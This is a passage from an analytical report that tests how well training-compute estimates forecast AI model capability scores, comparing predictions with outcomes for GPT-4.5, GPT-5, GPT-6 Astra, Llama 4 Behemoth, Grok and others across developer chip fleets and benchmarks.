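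Astra's scores are uneven in the same way. In September 2026 its overall ECI of 166 was the highest of any model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Practical work is even further from what the index measures. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that none of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for employees.

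## How compute-based forecasts have turned out

The first hard test of compute-based forecasts came in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was much stronger and very likely used less training compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 was fairly good. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, at Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26. The geometric mean of the two totals is 2.6e26.

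Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. On those figures, GPT-4 took about 0.8 million H100-days. GPT-4.5 took between 3.6 million and 16.5 million, or roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in the middle case.

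With that ratio, the ECI formula from the previous section gives a forecast of 144 to 149 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4 scores 126, ten times the compute adds 9 points, and two years of algorithmic progress at 3 to 6 times a year add 9 to 14. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast was 6 to 12 points too high. Uncertainty in GPT-4's own score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, could explain up to 5 points of the miss.

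Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored higher on the ECI, at 141.8, with about an eighth of the compute. You believes OpenAI also found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4.5 scores 3 points higher on the ECI.

The formula erred in the other direction for GPT-5, underestimating its score. Even if GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, five months of progress at 6 times a year would have raised the score only to 141, but GPT-5 scored 150. The two errors largely cancel over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If GPT-5 used between one and ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula gives 143 to 153.

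Many people expected GPT-5 to use far more training compute than it did. One commenter on the prediction-market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* started from Grok-3's 4.6e26 FLOP and assumed that frontier training compute doubled every five months. For a release four to seven months after Grok-3, the commenter estimated about 1e27 FLOP. GPT-5 came out within that window but was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

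Checking the 1e27 forecast against OpenAI's GPU fleet would have raised doubts about it. Josh You told Transformer that such a run needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 for everything it did. He said that setting aside about half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible."

### Trading pre-training for post-training

A chip shortage explains why GPT-5 wasn't huge, but not how a smaller run produced a better model. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had focused on post-training because extra compute improved the model more there. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also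 required far less additional compute, because post-training started from such a small base.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The $200 million is only a round number. In the same article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, at around $500 million, and our middle case is about $370 million at $2 per H100-hour.

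OpenAI could have applied the techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and chips for experiments, because a larger model takes longer to run through its practice tasks. OpenAI also needed good post-training data, which takes time to collect, and Anthropic was beating it at coding. OpenAI may also have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run, though it could have distilled a large model into a small one.

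Epoch AI acknowledges that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. The figure also covers only the final run and leaves out experiments, on which OpenAI's spending was rising. Even the final run is hard to define, because if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, an estimator has to decide whether to count the large model's compute towards the smaller model's total.

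We can test the figure on models that developers released both with and without reasoning training. The table converts each gain in Epoch AI's ECI scores into compute at 4.0 points per unit of the natural logarithm, so a tenfold saving would appear as a gain of about 9 points. For o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, we assume, as Epoch AI does, that GPT-4o was the base.

| Model without reasoning | Reasoning version | Gain in ECI | Equivalent increase in training compute |
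|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | o1 (142.7) | 13.6 | 30 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | 5 times |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.7 | 4 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 (135.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.2) | 1.0 | 1.3 times |

Only o1 gained more than the tenfold figure implies. It came out four months after that version of GPT-4o, so it probably had other improvements. The Gemini result is weak evidence because the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash has an interval from 124 to 137. All four gains include the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering. Tenfold is a reasonable order of magnitude, but a forecaster who applied it to a particular model could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

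The saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If a run started with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the two would cost the same after four months. After eight months, post-training would cost $200 million, and the whole run would cost as much as GPT-4.5 in the illustration. Epoch AI therefore expected such growth to last not much more than a year, after which better models would again need larger runs.

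### The GPT-6 forecast

On September 26, 2025, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast that OpenAI's next flagship model, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that shortages of good pre-training data or of practice environments could prevent this.

The forecast was right about GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI called Astra its largest training run. PC Gamer quoted Greg Brockman as saying it was the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-4.5's cluster had at most 100,000, the top of Epoch AI's range. If Astra used 100,000 B200s for 60 to 180 days, as assumed earlier, it took 15 million to 46 million H100e-days. GPT-4.5's range ends at 16.5 million, so the two ranges barely overlap.

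That forecast was easy to satisfy, though, because it gave no size. In the autumn of 2025, You was more specific and told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. The middle estimate for Astra is 1.7e27, so he was probably wrong by some months. If Astra's chips worked mainly with 16-bit numbers, the estimate falls to about 8.6e26, which would make him right. The name "GPT-6" also causes a problem, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with a new base model, in April 2026, and a strict reader could call that the next flagship. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's size, so the forecast could not be scored on that reading.

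An accurate estimate of a training run's size was a poor guide to how good the model would be. Astra's ECI of 166 is 28 points above GPT-4.5's. In the middle case, Astra used about 3.3 times as much chip time, which accounts for roughly 5 of those points. The most favorable ends of both ranges account for only 10. The rest came from 18 months of improvements in algorithms, data and post-training, and from using more compute when answering. PC Gamer also reports that a large part of Astra's compute apparently went into safety and alignment, which probably added little to its benchmark scores.

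Sam Altman's forecast was partly right. In a March 2026 remark about Abilene, he hoped the model in training would be the best in the world "by a lot", according to the *GPT 6* tracker. He may have meant Astra, which led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 ECI points, or GPT-5.5, whose Pro version led the best competitor by nearly 6 points when it came out.

### Large runs that did not lead

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used 5.2e25 FLOP in training, about 1.5 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the formula, that difference is worth about 2 ECI points. Based on compute alone, Behemoth would have scored around 144 in April 2025, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model then available.

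Meta postponed the release of its Behemoth model from June to "fall or later" after engineers struggled to improve it substantially, according to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). In July, Analytics India Magazine, citing The New York Times, reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, and had considered abandoning it. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* called the model an "epic fail" the same month.

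The models with the most training compute were often not the best ones, and Behemoth is an extreme case. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56 times over the same period.

xAI's models also fit that pattern. Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, scored 139.1. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.7 a few weeks earlier, and DeepSeek had pre-trained its base model with about 3.3e24 FLOP, 140 times less. Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, scored 146.9, slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro from the month before. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result."

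In other cases the compute estimate may have been wrong. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, 4.4 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure. That increase should add 6 points under the formula, even without progress in algorithms, but Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points higher. Epoch AI labels its Opus 4 estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction, so Opus 4 may have been a smaller run than listed.

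### Compute rank and capability rank

Comparing whole companies avoids having to guess the size of each run. The result depends on whether the estimator counts the chips a company owns, the chips at its largest site or the chips its AI lab uses.

Chip ownership and site size did not predict which company would have the top model in 2026. Google owned the most AI chips, and SpaceXAI ran the largest site for most of the year, but neither had the top model on the ECI or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September. Astra led the ECI. In a comparison OpenAI published, Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Anthropic models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model in the comparison, scored 58.7.

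Chips in use are a better guide. The table compares Epoch AI's fleet estimates, including its later revision for SpaceXAI, with each developer's best ECI score at two dates.

| Developer | Chips in use, end of 2025 (H100e) | Best ECI, end of 2025 | Best ECI, start of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 150.0 | 162.5 |
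| Meta | 1.00 million | 133.0 | 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 146.9 | 153.9 |

At the end of 2025, the top three developers were in the same order on both measures, and only Meta and SpaceXAI had swapped places. A random ordering of five developers would match at least that closely about 4% of the time. But the order doesn't show the size of the gaps. Meta had over 50% more chips than SpaceXAI but was 14 points behind, because it had released no strong model since Llama 4.

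By August 2026 Anthropic had passed both Google and OpenAI, and OpenAI retook the lead with Astra in September. The fleet figures were eight months old by then, and Anthropic had been adding capacity quickly, so the change isn't clear evidence against compute as a predictor. Google's best score still came from February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were within a point of each other, well inside their error ranges.

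Chinese developers are harder to account for. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, higher than the best model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI at the time. The leading American models had passed that level on March 5 with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. By the same measure, Kimi K2 Thinking had been nearly seven months behind in November 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by six to seven months.

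China's largest known AI sites have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute, so a forecast based on site size would have put Chinese developers much further behind the leaders than they are. Because followers can copy methods and learn from the leaders' models, a developer's compute is a better guide to whether it can lead than to how far behind it will fall.

### Forecasts by independent analysts

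Analysts on forums sometimes make precise predictions before the evidence is available, and these predictions are the fairest test of the methods. The first five forecasts in the table come from one prolific forum commenter, who worked mainly from chip counts and the power capacity of known sites. The last two are the forecasts by Epoch AI and You discussed above.

| Forecast | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
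| GPT-4.5 would use about 2e26 to 3e26 FLOP | Early 2025, before release | Fits the cluster evidence (1.2e26 to 5.6e26) |
| GPT-5 would use about 2e27 FLOP and appear in late 2025 at the earliest | Early 2025 | Released in August, with less compute than GPT-4.5 |
| Abilene's first two buildings would hold about 100,000 chips by summer 2025, enough for a run of 1e27 to 2e27 FLOP | Before they opened | Size right; both buildings running by late December |
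| All of Abilene, about 400,000 chips, would be online between February and June 2026 | After July 2025 | Size right; last buildings running around November |
| Gemini 3 would probably come out in early 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Released November 18, 2025 |
| Epoch AI: GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 | September 2025 | Right |
| You, in Transformer: no new run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027 | Autumn 2025 | Probably wrong |

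The commenter estimated cluster sizes well. OpenAI later confirmed both the site and the approximate number of GPUs for a run that fits the third forecast. The FLOP estimate has less independent support, because outsiders estimate Astra's compute with the same formula and nearly the same inputs. The forecast hardware dates were about five months too early. The fourth forecast relied on a remark by Crusoe's chief executive that the remaining buildings would come online in "just over 200 days", so Crusoe was partly responsible for the error.

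The GPT-5 forecast was off by roughly a factor of eight, and by more if GPT-5 was much smaller than GPT-4.5. The commenter assumed that OpenAI would use about 100 times as much compute for each full version number, as it had before. The commenter did acknowledge that if GPT-5 came out in May 2025, as rumored, it would mean OpenAI had changed its naming. One person objected at the time that Altman had described GPT-5 as a system that would include o3, an existing reasoning model. Another doubted that OpenAI tied version numbers to compute at all, and suggested that it would have called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5" if the model had been good enough. Epoch AI similarly wrote later that GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5.

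A forum post written before GPT-5 was too pessimistic. It argued that going much beyond GPT-5 would need a data center of 1 to 2.5 GW, which didn't exist and would take years to build. It predicted that growth in effective compute would drop from about 22 times a year to about 4 times. Three American sites passed 1 GW in 2026. The best ECI score rose by 20 points in the year before GPT-5 and by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, so progress slowed, but by less than the post implied. The post was right that developers would put more effort into improving software and use more compute per answer.

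Epoch AI extrapolated its trends to forecast about 30 notable models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is near, but the forecast will be hard to check because most developers no longer disclose enough to count these models.

### The overall trend and particular skills

The most accurate forecasts did not take individual models into account. A forecaster in September 2025 could have drawn a line from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, to GPT-5, which scored 150. That line rises 14.8 points a year and reaches 165.9 on September 3, 2026. Astra, released that day, scored 166.

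The match is partly luck, because the result depends on where the line starts. A line starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 rises 9.9 points a year and gives a forecast of 161. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecaster had to recognise that change to choose the right starting point. Epoch AI also revises its scores, so a forecaster in 2025 would have had slightly different numbers. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in another.

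Even the less accurate line missed by only 5 points over 13 months, a smaller error than the formula made for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a forecaster would expect steady growth in capability if total compute matters more than any one run. The trend may have sped up since. The best ECI score was 173 by late 2026, when Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranked that model 71st of 242. Growth of 14 points a year from Astra's 166 would have brought the best score to about 169 by the end of November.

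Forecasts of particular skills have been much less accurate. OpenAI's launch table for Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, and with Claude Fable 5.1. A dash means OpenAI gave no score.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing string-quartet scores (1 is best) | 0.19 | 0.84 | – |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
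| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Astra's training run more than quadrupled one score and left another almost unchanged. On DeepSWE, Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash came within half a point of Astra. OpenAI chose the tests and reported the best result at any effort setting, so the table probably overstates Astra's performance, but that doesn't explain why the gains were so uneven. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, which fits the jump on AutomationBench.

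Results for GPT-5 and Grok 4 were just as mixed a year earlier. GPT-5 had the higher ECI and a longer METR time horizon, at 3 hours 23 minutes against 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. But Grok 4 did better on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC visual puzzles, scoring 16% to GPT-5's 10%.
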